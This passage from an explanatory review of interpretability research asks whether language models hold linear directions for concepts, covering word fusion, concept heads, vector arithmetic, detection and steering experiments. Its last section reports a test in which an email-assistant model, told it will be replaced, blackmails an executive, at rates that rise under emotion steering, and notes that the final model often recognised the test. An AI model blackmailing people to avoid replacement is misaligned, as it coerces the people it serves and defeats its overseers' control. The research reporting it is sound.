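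Kaplan and colleagues tested which word the activation represents by artificially splitting words that have their own token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They checked whether the activation at "ts" was closer to the model's input vector for "cats" than to that of any other token. The original word's vector was the closest for more than 80% of the words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. With typos instead of artificial splits, the model still recovered the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

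A word that really consists of several tokens has no input vector to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues took the activation from its last token and inserted it into a new prompt, in place of a word the model was asked to repeat. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b wrote out the complete word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. Most words became decodable after three to five layers and some took up to 15, but 22.6% never became decodable. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", its store of whole words.

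This result also makes "erasure" a slightly misleading name. If the model can write out "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" from one vector, that vector must still determine the tokens. The information has changed into a form that a linear probe trained on all kinds of tokens does not detect.

Kaplan and colleagues describe two steps in combining a word's tokens into one representation. In the first two or three layers, the last token attends heavily to the earlier ones through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions. After that, it attends to them very little. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to act as a memory, then add a representation of the whole word.

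An intervention by Kaplan and colleagues supports the second step. For words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", they removed only the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, which affected about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could decode fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs made little difference. They also split country names in two and asked Llama-2-7b for the capital. It answered correctly 88% of the time with nothing removed, 74% after random removals, and 41% after they removed the outputs that matched the country.

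The fused vectors work as new vocabulary entries. Kaplan and colleagues mapped them into the model's input and output vocabularies and briefly trained a small correction, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Next-token accuracy was 51.9% on English Wikipedia text, compared with 52.2% for the original model, and 53.2% on Arabic text, compared with 53.5%. The model also had 10.5% to 14.5% fewer tokens to process across the three datasets tested. The fused representation is much more than an average of its tokens' vectors, since accuracy on Arabic fell to 21.1% when Kaplan and colleagues gave each new word that average instead.

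### A point for each word is not a direction for a concept

Suppose a model stored 100,000 words and names by giving each one a random vector and writing it at the word's last token. Probes for the individual tokens could fail at that position, the model could write out each word from its vector, and the vectors could serve as vocabulary entries. But the vectors for "funeral", "widow" and "ashes" would be no more similar to each other than to the vector for "carburettor", so the model would have no direction for grief.

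A fused unit is a point in activation space, whereas a concept direction is common to many points. The vector for "northeastern" could be a token-level feature in the sense used here, since it is tied to one narrow set of tokens. The typo experiment gives slightly stronger evidence of a concept direction because several spellings lead to the same representation, but they are still spellings of one word. Expressions that share a meaning but no tokens would be a better test.

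### Attention heads that copy meanings

Some parts of a model treat a translation and its original alike. An attention head is a component that reads from earlier positions in the text and writes what it finds to the current one. Induction heads are a long-known type of attention head that helps a model repeat text by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. Because they copy one token at a time, they are little help in translating "pommes de terre" as "potatoes".

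In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of attention head, which copies whole words. They tested Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Each prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by a name or word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The same random run then appears again, followed by "w". They took one head's output from just before this second "w" and inserted it at the same position in a prompt whose first half they had replaced to remove "waxwing". If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head must have carried information about more than the next token.

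The heads that did this most strongly, the concept induction heads, read from the end of the word they were about to copy, while ordinary token induction heads read from the next token to be copied. The top heads of the two kinds overlapped little. When Feucht and colleagues repeated the test with random sequences in place of words, the largest effects were at least three times smaller, so the concept heads seem to copy meaningful units rather than any run of several tokens.

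They then disabled each kind of head by replacing its output with its average on unrelated text, and had the models copy or translate lists of ten words. Llama-2-7b got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms without the concept heads, but could still copy nonsense. When the token heads were disabled instead, it could no longer copy nonsense but still managed the tasks that depend on meaning. It could copy English words in both cases, because either kind of head is enough. The two Llama models and OLMo behaved similarly, but the effect of disabling token heads in Pythia was less clear.

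Disabling 32 token heads also changed how Llama-2-7b repeated a sentence it had just seen. The model changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and moved other phrases around without changing the meaning much. When asked to repeat a short Python loop, Llama-3-8b wrote an equivalent one-line expression. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that led one patient to read "canary" as "parrot".

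### Changing the word but not the language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models represent a word's meaning separately from its language. They gave a model five pairs of words in two languages, followed by a word to translate. They then inserted activations from this prompt into another prompt with a different word and a different pair of languages. If meaning and language are separate, it should be possible to transfer one without the other. They concluded that the models have concept representations that don't depend on the language.

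Feucht and colleagues used the same design to test the concept heads alone. In Llama-2-7b, they took these heads' outputs from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into one that translates another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with about 80 heads. They also tested function vector heads, which other researchers had identified as carrying the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. When they moved these heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model still translated the original word, but into English instead of Russian.

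This is better evidence for a shared representation than fused words are, because a Spanish input supplied something that the model could express in Chinese. But it doesn't establish a single direction, because the intervention replaced the outputs of dozens of heads for every token the model generated, and those outputs could vary along many dimensions. Translations are also an easy case, since they name the same thing. A direction for grief would have to be common to texts that aren't translations of each other, such as a funeral notice and a sentence about an empty chair.

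### Word arithmetic in separate subspaces

Word analogies come closer to testing for a direction. They test whether the same step leads from one word to the other in many pairs, such as from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen". Older word vectors perform unevenly on these tests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, one set of such vectors, scores 75% on one test but under 30% on BATS, a larger one.

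Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing on the activations of Llama-2-7b. They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to" for places, and took the activation at the word's last token. They then checked whether the result was closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. With unmodified activations, the correct word was closest in 47% of the capital-city analogies.

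Their explanation for the failures is that an activation also holds information that has nothing to do with the analogy, such as how the word is spelled. A made-up example shows how this can ruin the arithmetic. Let the first coordinate identify the country, the second say whether the word is a capital, and the third describe its spelling:

| Word | Activation |
|---|---|
| Greece | (1, 0, 0) |
| Athens | (1, 1, 4) |
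| China | (3, 0, 1) |
| Beijing | (3, 1, 0) |

Athens − Greece + China is (3, 1, 5). This is 5 units from Beijing and about 2.2 from Athens, so the nearest word is one already in the question. Without the third coordinate, the result is (3, 1), which is exactly Beijing.

Feucht and colleagues used the concept heads to remove the irrelevant part. Each head multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix before writing the result. They added up the matrices of the top 80 concept heads and multiplied every activation by the sum. Accuracy on capital cities rose from 47% to 80%, about as high as when the model answers after seeing five examples. The corresponding matrix for the token heads helped with changes of form such as "code" to "coding", where they report about 80% accuracy, compared with about 30% for unmodified activations. Accuracy stayed high even when they reduced the matrices to 256 of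 the 4,096 dimensions.

In these results, the step from a country to its capital is roughly constant within a subspace of a few hundred dimensions, and spelling has a different subspace. They don't support the stronger claim that one fixed geometry covers all of a word's properties. The evidence comes from one model, and the search for the nearest word covered only the words in the task, which is easier than searching the whole vocabulary. Other subspaces may reflect a word's role in the prompt rather than its meaning. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) describes three-dimensional subspaces in six models where tokens cluster by whether they are the question, the separator or the answer.

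A model cannot compute some relations by adding one constant vector. If adding s turned each word into its opposite, then "possible" + s = "impossible" and "impossible" + s = "possible". Adding the two equations gives 2s = 0, so the two words would need the same vector. Relations that map many words to one have a similar problem. "Remember" and "rabbit" both start with R, so if adding the same vector to each gave "R", those two words would also need the same vector. Feucht and colleagues found poor accuracy on such tasks, which is consistent with this argument. A model can still answer these questions by other means.

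Whether the model itself uses the capital-city step is a separate question. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Medium produced a vector that, when added to the representation of Poland, led to the output "Warsaw". Feucht and colleagues suspect that this is the same vector as the difference between Athens and Greece, but they have not shown that it is.

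### Large Concept Models

One can also build a model that works only with whole units, instead of looking for them inside a token model. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model, built at Meta, which treats each sentence as one "concept". This usage is much broader than in work on concept vectors, since a single sentence can express grief, name a widow and describe a church.

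The Large Concept Model relies on an existing system, *SONAR* (2023), whose encoder compresses a sentence into a single vector. The decoder reconstructs the sentence from that vector alone. SONAR's training includes translation between English and 200 languages, which pushes a sentence and its translation towards similar vectors. The Large Concept Model predicts the vector of the next sentence from the vectors of the sentences so far, while the encoder and decoder stay fixed.

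The obvious training objective, minimising the squared distance between the predicted vector and the true one, rewards predicting an average. Suppose a story is equally likely to continue with "She said yes", at 1 on some axis, or "She said no", at −1. Predicting 1 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Predicting 0 always gives a squared error of 1, so training favours 0, even if no sensible sentence has a vector there.

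Barrault and colleagues found signs of this in a version with 1.6 billion parameters. On short stories, its predictions were closer to the true vectors than those of the other versions, with a distance of 0.177 compared with at least 0.233. But when they decoded the predictions into text and encoded that text again, the distance rose to 0.237, no better than the others. The decoded sentences also had little connection with the preceding text. The difference in means has a related weakness, since the average of many activations need not resemble any activation the model produces.

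They tried two remedies. The first is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the earlier sentences, so it can produce one plausible continuation. The second builds each vector from entries in 64 learned codebooks, so the model selects from a finite set of pieces. After further training on stories, the two diffusion versions scored 0.968 and 0.938 for coherence, the codebook versions 0.847 and 0.704, and the squared-error version 0.482. An ordinary token model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the same data, scored 0.984.

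Barrault and colleagues then scaled up a diffusion version to 7 billion parameters. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, its summaries overlapped more with the human ones than Llama-3.1-8B's did (23.7 against 20.4). But it scored only 0.683 on an automatic test of fluency, against Llama's 0.941, and much lower than Llama on covering the main ideas. Barrault and colleagues suggest that such tests may favour text written by language models. That can't explain the fluency result on XSum, because the human summaries scored 0.987. Llama also did better at summarising long documents.

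The strongest result is that the model could summarise news in 42 languages after training only on English. It scored 30.4 on Vietnamese, and on the six tested languages that both models officially support, it averaged 20.2 to Llama's 19.7. This shows that a model can do useful work with vectors that mostly leave out which language the text is in. It is not evidence that token models develop such vectors on their own, because here the translation training produced them.

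Distances between SONAR vectors are also an imperfect guide to meaning. Barrault and colleagues added noise to the vectors of 50 million pieces of text and found that a small change to some vectors destroyed their meaning. Links, references, identifiers and numbers were the most fragile, and short technical phrases could be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. A direction that changes meaning smoothly in one part of such a space may not do so in another. Meta's researchers acknowledged that they still had a long way to go to match the leading token models (quoted in InfoQ, 2025).

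### Predicting sentences but training on tokens

Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) later brought tokens back into training in *SONAR-LLM*. Their model still predicts sentence vectors, but they score each prediction by feeding it into the fixed decoder and measuring how much probability the decoder gives to each token of the true next sentence. A vector that decodes into nonsense therefore scores badly, even if it is close to the target vector.

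They trained each kind of model on simple children's stories, at a size corresponding to a token model with 900 million parameters, and had GPT-4o grade the continuations:

| Model | Grammar | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Large Concept Model, diffusion | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Large Concept Model, squared error | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

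The new training objective closed much of the gap to the token model. In a separate summarization test, a larger SONAR-LLM scored 18.5 on XSum, fairly close to the token model's 20.2. It fell further behind, with 15.5 to the token model's 19.3, on a dataset where good summaries reuse more of the original wording.

SONAR-LLM was particularly weak at exact detail. When it had to find a number in a long text, it gave exactly the right number 21.6% of the time, or 41% if the decoder could also adapt during training. Similarly, the token models with disabled token heads kept the meaning of a sentence but lost its wording, so a representation of the whole can be good enough for a summary without preserving details such as a telephone number.

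### Predicting chunks alongside tokens

More recent models use shorter units. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes a model that compresses each fixed-size group of tokens into one vector and predicts the next vector. A decoder accurately turns each vector back into its tokens. There are infinitely many possible vectors, so the model can't use softmax to assign each one a probability and must be trained differently.

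*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptLM, which predicts the next concept as well as the next token. A concept here is the average of the activations of every four consecutive tokens. This vector is cut into segments, each with a codebook of 64 typical values. Twelve segments would allow 64¹², or about 5 × 10²¹, combinations. The model predicts the next concept as a weighted average of these values and adds this prediction to the activations it uses to predict the coming tokens. The addition has the same form as steering, but the model has learned to use the added vector. Training again uses squared error, so the predicted concept may blend several continuations. This should do less harm than in the Large Concept Model because ConceptLM still chooses each token separately.

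In a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, ConceptLM averaged 44.0% on nine tests, compared with 42.8% for a token model with extra layers to match its size. It is less clear that predicting concepts caused the gain, because ContextLM, which also processes text in chunks but isn't explicitly trained to predict them, averaged 43.9%. At 1.5 billion parameters, ContextLM was slightly better at predicting text on average. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a part of the model that works on a coarser scale. When Liu, Song and their colleagues added concept prediction to the existing Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 0.4 points higher than a token-level counterpart on four benchmarks.

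The approach has since worked at a larger scale. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), from the Intern-NCP Team at Shanghai AI Lab, presents a model with 8.9 billion parameters trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. The model reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, a token model trained on the same data, after 51.3% of those tokens. After full training, it scored 2.45 points higher than OLMo-3-7B on average across a set of benchmarks and 5.99 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Part of this advantage could come from its larger size. It used 85% as much computation as a token model of equal size and came close to the same training loss. Based on controlled experiments, the team attributes gains to both the chunk-level architecture and the task of predicting concepts.

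Such gains show that predicting several tokens' worth of content is useful for training, but the units called concepts are just fixed-length groups of tokens. A group can end in the middle of "northeastern", or consist of four tokens that express no concept, such as "of the one that". The training objective favors vectors that help predict what comes next, and doesn't require the vectors for two chunks about grief to have anything in common.

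## Detection experiments: whether the vector tracks the concept or the vocabulary around it

If a model has a direction for grief, its activations on a funeral notice and on a sentence about an empty chair should both extend along it. In a detection experiment, researchers compute a vector from some texts, use it to score held-out texts, and check whether those about the concept score higher. If they do, the vector picks up something these texts share. But texts about grief also share words, so a vector that tracks only those words can do very well on this test.

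### Measuring detection

Most studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

In the three-dimensional example, the two grief texts score 4.43 and 2.53. The other texts, including the letter about parking permits and the extremely formal text, score 0, 0.63, 1.26 and 2.53. When each grief text is paired with each of the others, the grief text scores higher in seven of the eight pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 7.5/8, or 0.94.

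A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly on rare concepts. Suppose a detector catches 90% of texts about grief and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which is typical of an AUROC of about 0.98. If one text in a hundred is about grief, then out of 10,000 texts it flags 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 15% of the flagged texts are about grief.

### Concept activation vectors

The method became popular in image recognition. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which come from linear classifiers, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For "striped", the classifier separates a network's activations on pictures of striped things from its activations on random pictures. On held-out pictures, classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects became more accurate in later layers.

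Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a random set, so Kim and colleagues trained each concept's vector about 500 times against different random pictures. They kept a concept only if its measured influence on the network was consistent. This removes vectors that reflect chance, but not those that reflect something that regularly appears with the concept. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because chief executives often wear suits. If most of the pictures of chief executives show suits, repeating the training would not remove this association.

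### Feature Stories

Scherbakov and colleagues applied the difference in means to 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty, chosen for their relevance to AI safety. Two language models wrote the dataset, *Feature Stories*, which contains 2,072,000 short stories based on one- or two-sentence descriptions of the pairs. The stories cover five languages and ten genres, including diaries, news and fables, and cost about $500 to generate. The researchers extracted vectors from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b.

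In three of these models, they tested whether the vectors work on unfamiliar kinds of story. They left out one language, genre or story-writing model, computed the vectors from the rest, and scored the stories they had left out. They also compared each vector with one computed from the omitted stories alone:

| Omitted group | Median AUROC | Median cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
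| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One story-writing model | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

These stories are an easy test because each was written to express one side of a pair clearly. For a harder test, the team searched 128,000 real chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages of web text. They kept the 128 highest-scoring texts for each side of each pair and had another language model check the passages in them where the vector responded most strongly. All 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in each model family, and at least 1,025 had 16 or more. Broad contrasts such as formality and casualness had the most examples, and specialised ones such as safe memory access and memory errors the fewest.

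The checking model found a clear example in 49–54% of the candidates, which is impressive for concepts absent from most texts. However, the model was told which side each passage was supposed to express, so it may have been lenient. A keyword search might also find many of these examples, so retrieving them does not show that the vector tracks the concept rather than its vocabulary.

### Good detection with an unstable vector

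A vector computed from a few stories can detect a concept well, even though its direction still depends heavily on which stories were used. With only eight stories per side, the median AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two vectors computed from different sets of eight stories had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC rose to 0.985 to 0.997 and the cosine to 0.91 to 0.93.

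Averaging explains most of this. Suppose each estimate is the true vector v plus a random error, and the errors are nearly perpendicular to v and to each other, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions are. If the squared length of the error is r times that of v, then

cosine between two estimates = 1/(1 + r)

A cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 implies that r is between about 1.1 and 1.6, so the error is longer than the vector. Increasing the number of stories from 8 to 128 divides r by 16, which predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, matching the observed values. Detection can work with fewer stories because random errors mostly point in directions along which the two kinds of story barely differ, so they make the scores noisier without biasing them towards either kind.

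By the same calculation, the cosine between an eight-story vector and the true one is only 0.62 to 0.69. Very different directions can therefore separate the same texts, and we can't tell from a high AUROC which of them, if any, the model uses to represent the concept. Comparing concepts takes much more data than detecting them. If two concepts had a true cosine of 0.8, their eight-story vectors would typically have a cosine of only about 0.34. With 500 matched stories per side, two independent vectors for the same pair have a cosine of 0.994–0.995, so sampling error is negligible in the full dataset.

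### What the opposite removes

Scherbakov and colleagues use a contrasting pair to define the direction, partly because centring can give a vector that is too general. For example, earlier work on emotion vectors compared each emotion with the average of all the others. Most of the others are negative, so a vector for calm computed this way mostly measures how positive a text is. It also changes if the list of emotions changes. Contrasting calm with anxiety gives a more specific direction.

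The subtraction also discards whatever the two sides share. To measure what they share, the team averaged the means of the two sides and subtracted the mean of all stories. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the resulting vector was about as long as the concept vector (a ratio of 0.95) and nearly perpendicular to it. A vector for courage and cowardice would therefore omit much of what the model represents about danger. It could give a score near zero both to a shopping list and to a frightening story in which nobody has reacted yet.

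If the opposite of grief is joy, the grief vector may separate sad texts from happy ones perfectly without separating grief from disappointment. Neighbouring concepts get very similar vectors. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth and coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy and indifference. The data are precise enough to distinguish the two vectors, but a high score on one is weak evidence for that concept in particular.

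### Separating a concept from its words

Matched stories can still differ in vocabulary. "Sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. To test how well vocabulary alone identifies a concept, Scherbakov and colleagues used word statistics as a control, as Gangloff does for mathematical concepts. The control reached a median AUROC of 0.986 on held-out English stories, and 0.984 after they removed common words such as "the" and "and". Near-perfect detection on these stories is therefore weak evidence that a vector tracks the concept rather than the vocabulary.

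Pairs whose two sides use similar words are more informative. Word counts reached only 0.719 for egoism and altruism, and 0.834 for truthfulness and lying. The model vectors for both pairs were among the slowest 5% to settle on a direction. Across pairs, vectors settled more slowly when the two sides had more similar vocabulary, so differences in vocabulary seem to make a direction easier to estimate.

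Three results suggest that the vectors don't depend only on surface words. The strongest is that the vectors still worked on languages omitted from training. A word counter trained on the other four languages would recognize almost nothing in a Mandarin story. The vectors therefore can't be just a list of particular spellings, but they could still be a list of word meanings if the model represents "sorry" and its translations alike.

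For ten pairs in English, the team also replaced each side's 30 most distinctive words with neutral ones such as "thing" and "place", then recomputed the vectors. Eight of the new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The other two were universalism, at 0.91, and a pair about utilitarian reasoning, at 0.78. Replacing 60 other words instead left the cosine at 0.98 or higher. A few conspicuous words therefore don't determine most of these vectors, but the vectors could still depend on vocabulary, because two sets of 200 stories can differ in many more than 60 words.

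The third result is that the vector doesn't simply respond to the current word. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation between a token's score and that token's own association with one side fell from 0.36 in the first layers to 0.075 at the output. The score's correlation with the preceding words was 0.44 at layer 22, where punctuation gave clearer readings than content words did. The score could still be a running total of the words so far, as one would expect if a model had only word features and added them up across the text.

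A better test would include texts that use the vocabulary without the concept, like the undertaker's price list. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes such texts in its benchmark of 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. These hard negatives use a word related to the concept, but in another sense. For a concept about rivers, for example, a hard negative might use "bank" in a text about money. The difference in means reached an average AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.914 for a classifier based on word counts.

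This gap is small, and it is hard to say how much of it reflects meaning. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts containing the concepts, while the Gemma models wrote the ordinary negatives, so both methods could partly succeed by recognising which model wrote a text. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, which limits this shortcut, but the average includes both kinds of negatives and so does not show how well either method handles the hard ones alone. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, which they say often favour token-level concepts over abstract ones, so high scores here may not carry over to abstract concepts such as grief or honesty.

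### When the researchers choose the wrong concept

A probe can also fail on a model that has a suitable direction, as happened with the Othello network. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that non-linear probes could recover the board position from the network's activations, while linear probes did poorly. Lee and colleagues cite an accuracy of 62–75% for linear probes on black and white pieces, which looked like evidence against linear representation.

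*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the problem was the choice of labels. The network represents each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% accuracy. Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the network plays both black and white moves, so who owns a piece matters more than its colour.

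A piece's colour is not a linear function of its ownership and whose turn it is. A piece is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and white in the other two cases. If these four cases are the corners of a square, with ownership on one axis and turn on the other, the black cases are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the white ones. This problem doesn't arise if only positions where black is to move are included, because "black" and "mine" are then the same label.

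When a linear probe fails, we can conclude only that no direction matches the researchers' labels on those inputs. A model could lack a direction for "this text expresses grief" but have one for "the narrator has lost someone". Researchers could find the right description of an Othello piece because there are few natural ways to describe one, but most concepts in language can be described in many more ways.

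### Validity and plausibility

Two concepts with independent definitions can also have overlapping vectors. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from the premises, and they call it plausible if its conclusion is true in the real world. The argument "all canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid but implausible. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct recognised 100% of the valid arguments with plausible conclusions as valid, but only 61% of those with implausible conclusions.

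In this model and Qwen3-14B, the vectors for validity and plausibility had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in the layers where they could control the models' answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared validity with two control concepts, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another, and found cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.13. The task about broader terms used the same words as the arguments, such as "labradors" and "dogs", so shared vocabulary does not explain the overlap between validity and plausibility.

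The way the researchers sorted the arguments might explain some of the overlap between validity and plausibility. They grouped the arguments by the model's own answers, and a model biased towards plausible conclusions puts more arguments with such conclusions in the "valid" group. The difference in means then picks up plausibility, just as the grief vector picked up formality. But the bias nearly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, while the overlap did not change significantly across the ten models tested.

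A more serious concern is that the vectors may partly represent the answer word the model is about to output. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the vectors from the last token before the answer, steering worked only in late layers, and "valid" and "true" are closely related words. The control tasks do not test this possibility well, because their answer words are less closely related in meaning.

The overlap between the validity and plausibility vectors affects behaviour, whatever its source. Adding the plausibility vector changed the models' judgments of validity, and models with more overlap tended to show more bias. A validity detector could therefore do well on ordinary arguments by responding largely to plausibility, because valid arguments of that kind often have true conclusions. A test for this has to include valid arguments with false conclusions and invalid arguments with true ones.

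### Detection without use

A high AUROC on new texts supports the formation claim that Lee and colleagues define, for the model, layer and texts tested. Only controls such as those above can show whether the linearly readable information is the concept. A detection experiment can't show whether the model uses that information, because it doesn't involve anything the model does after producing the activation. In the three-dimensional model, a vector would detect grief just as well if the later layers ignored the first coordinate completely.

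Kim and colleagues tested whether a network uses a concept to classify pictures, which computing a vector for the concept does not show. They nudged each picture's activation slightly along the concept vector and measured the share of a class's pictures, such as those of zebras, for which the network's score for that class rose. To validate this measure, they trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, some of which were wrong. They could compute vectors for both the captions and the objects, but accuracy on pictures without captions showed that the networks always relied mainly on the object for cabs, and sometimes on the caption for cucumbers. The measure closely matched this pattern.

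AxBench shows how far detection and steering can diverge in language models. Wu and colleagues had a language model give each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
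|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent that the concept describes | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well. Choosing an SAE latent by how well it detects the concept raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Prompting steered best, followed by three finetuning methods, which scored between 0.615 and 0.741.

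The low steering scores for SAEs partly reflect which latents Wu and colleagues used. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and describe the latents, and their scores came close to those of one of the finetuning methods on the same benchmark.

The *Feature Stories* vectors scored much higher than the difference in means did in AxBench, on a similar scale. Scherbakov and colleagues report averages of 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for gemma-2-9b, each at its best layer and strength. Their prompts were already on the theme of the concept, whereas in AxBench the model had to work the concept into answers to general instructions. They also used 1,000 matched stories per side, while AxBench used 72 unmatched examples. Strong steering sometimes damaged the text. At the highest strength, 47% of Qwen3-8B's answers were highly repetitive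 when the model was steered towards the second concept in a pair, compared with 1.9% for gemma-2-9b.

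## Intervention experiments: whether adding the vector makes the model use the concept

Suppose researchers add a grief vector to a model's activations while it describes a train journey, and the model writes that the traveller is going to a funeral. The later layers must have responded to the vector. It is harder to show that they respond to the same direction when nobody adds the vector.

### Strength and controls

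The experimenter chooses a layer, the token positions and a strength. A strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as a typical activation. A vector added too weakly has no effect, and if the strength is too high, the text becomes incoherent, as it did with some of the *Feature Stories* vectors. The experimenter also has to check fluency, because otherwise a model that only repeats "grief" would count as a success.

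Adding any large enough vector changes the model's output, so researchers also add random vectors of the same length as the concept vector. If the random vectors had the same effect, the effect would come from the size of the change and not the concept. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which steers models with vectors for pleasant and unpleasant states, draws its random vectors from a normal distribution and makes them perpendicular to each other.

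Adding a random vector is a rather lenient control, because later layers barely respond to most random directions. Vectors for other concepts are a stricter control. Subtracting the concept vector is also a useful check, because if adding it only damages the model, subtracting it should change the model's behaviour in the same way.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied these methods to a large commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in total. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, starting from the 50th token of each story, and centred the resulting vectors.

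They then collected emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions that together account for half the variation in the transcripts' activations, and removed these directions from the emotion vectors. In the earlier three-dimensional example, this step would remove formality from the grief vector if the neutral texts differed in formality.

The vectors respond to emotions that the text doesn't name. For instance, a message about a dog's death that morning activated the "sad" vector. In a more demanding test, the team changed only the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking, so vocabulary can't explain the results. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In a similar prompt, a clear difference between a safe and a dangerous dose appeared only in the later layers.

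These activations track the emotion relevant to the current text rather than a lasting mood. Their correlation with the emotional content of the assistant's answer was 0.87 at the last token before the answer, compared with 0.59 at the end of the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify a character's emotion even when the character was not expressing it. It did better than chance on held-out dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so they did not treat these results as evidence of a lasting state.

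Similar emotions, such as sadness and grief, have similar vectors. The main axis of variation among the vectors explains 26% of their variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The second axis explains 15% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this arrangement surprising, and expect that a simple text-embedding model applied to the same stories might show a similar one. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence about how the model uses the vectors.

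The team first tested whether steering changes the model's preferences. The model chose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and the team converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. They then added emotion vectors at strength 0.5 on the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activation had predicted the model's preferences without steering.

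### Blackmail and cheating

In the best-known test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The team used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test so often that it rarely resorted to blackmail.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail rate |
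|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Adding "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtracting "calm" | 66% |
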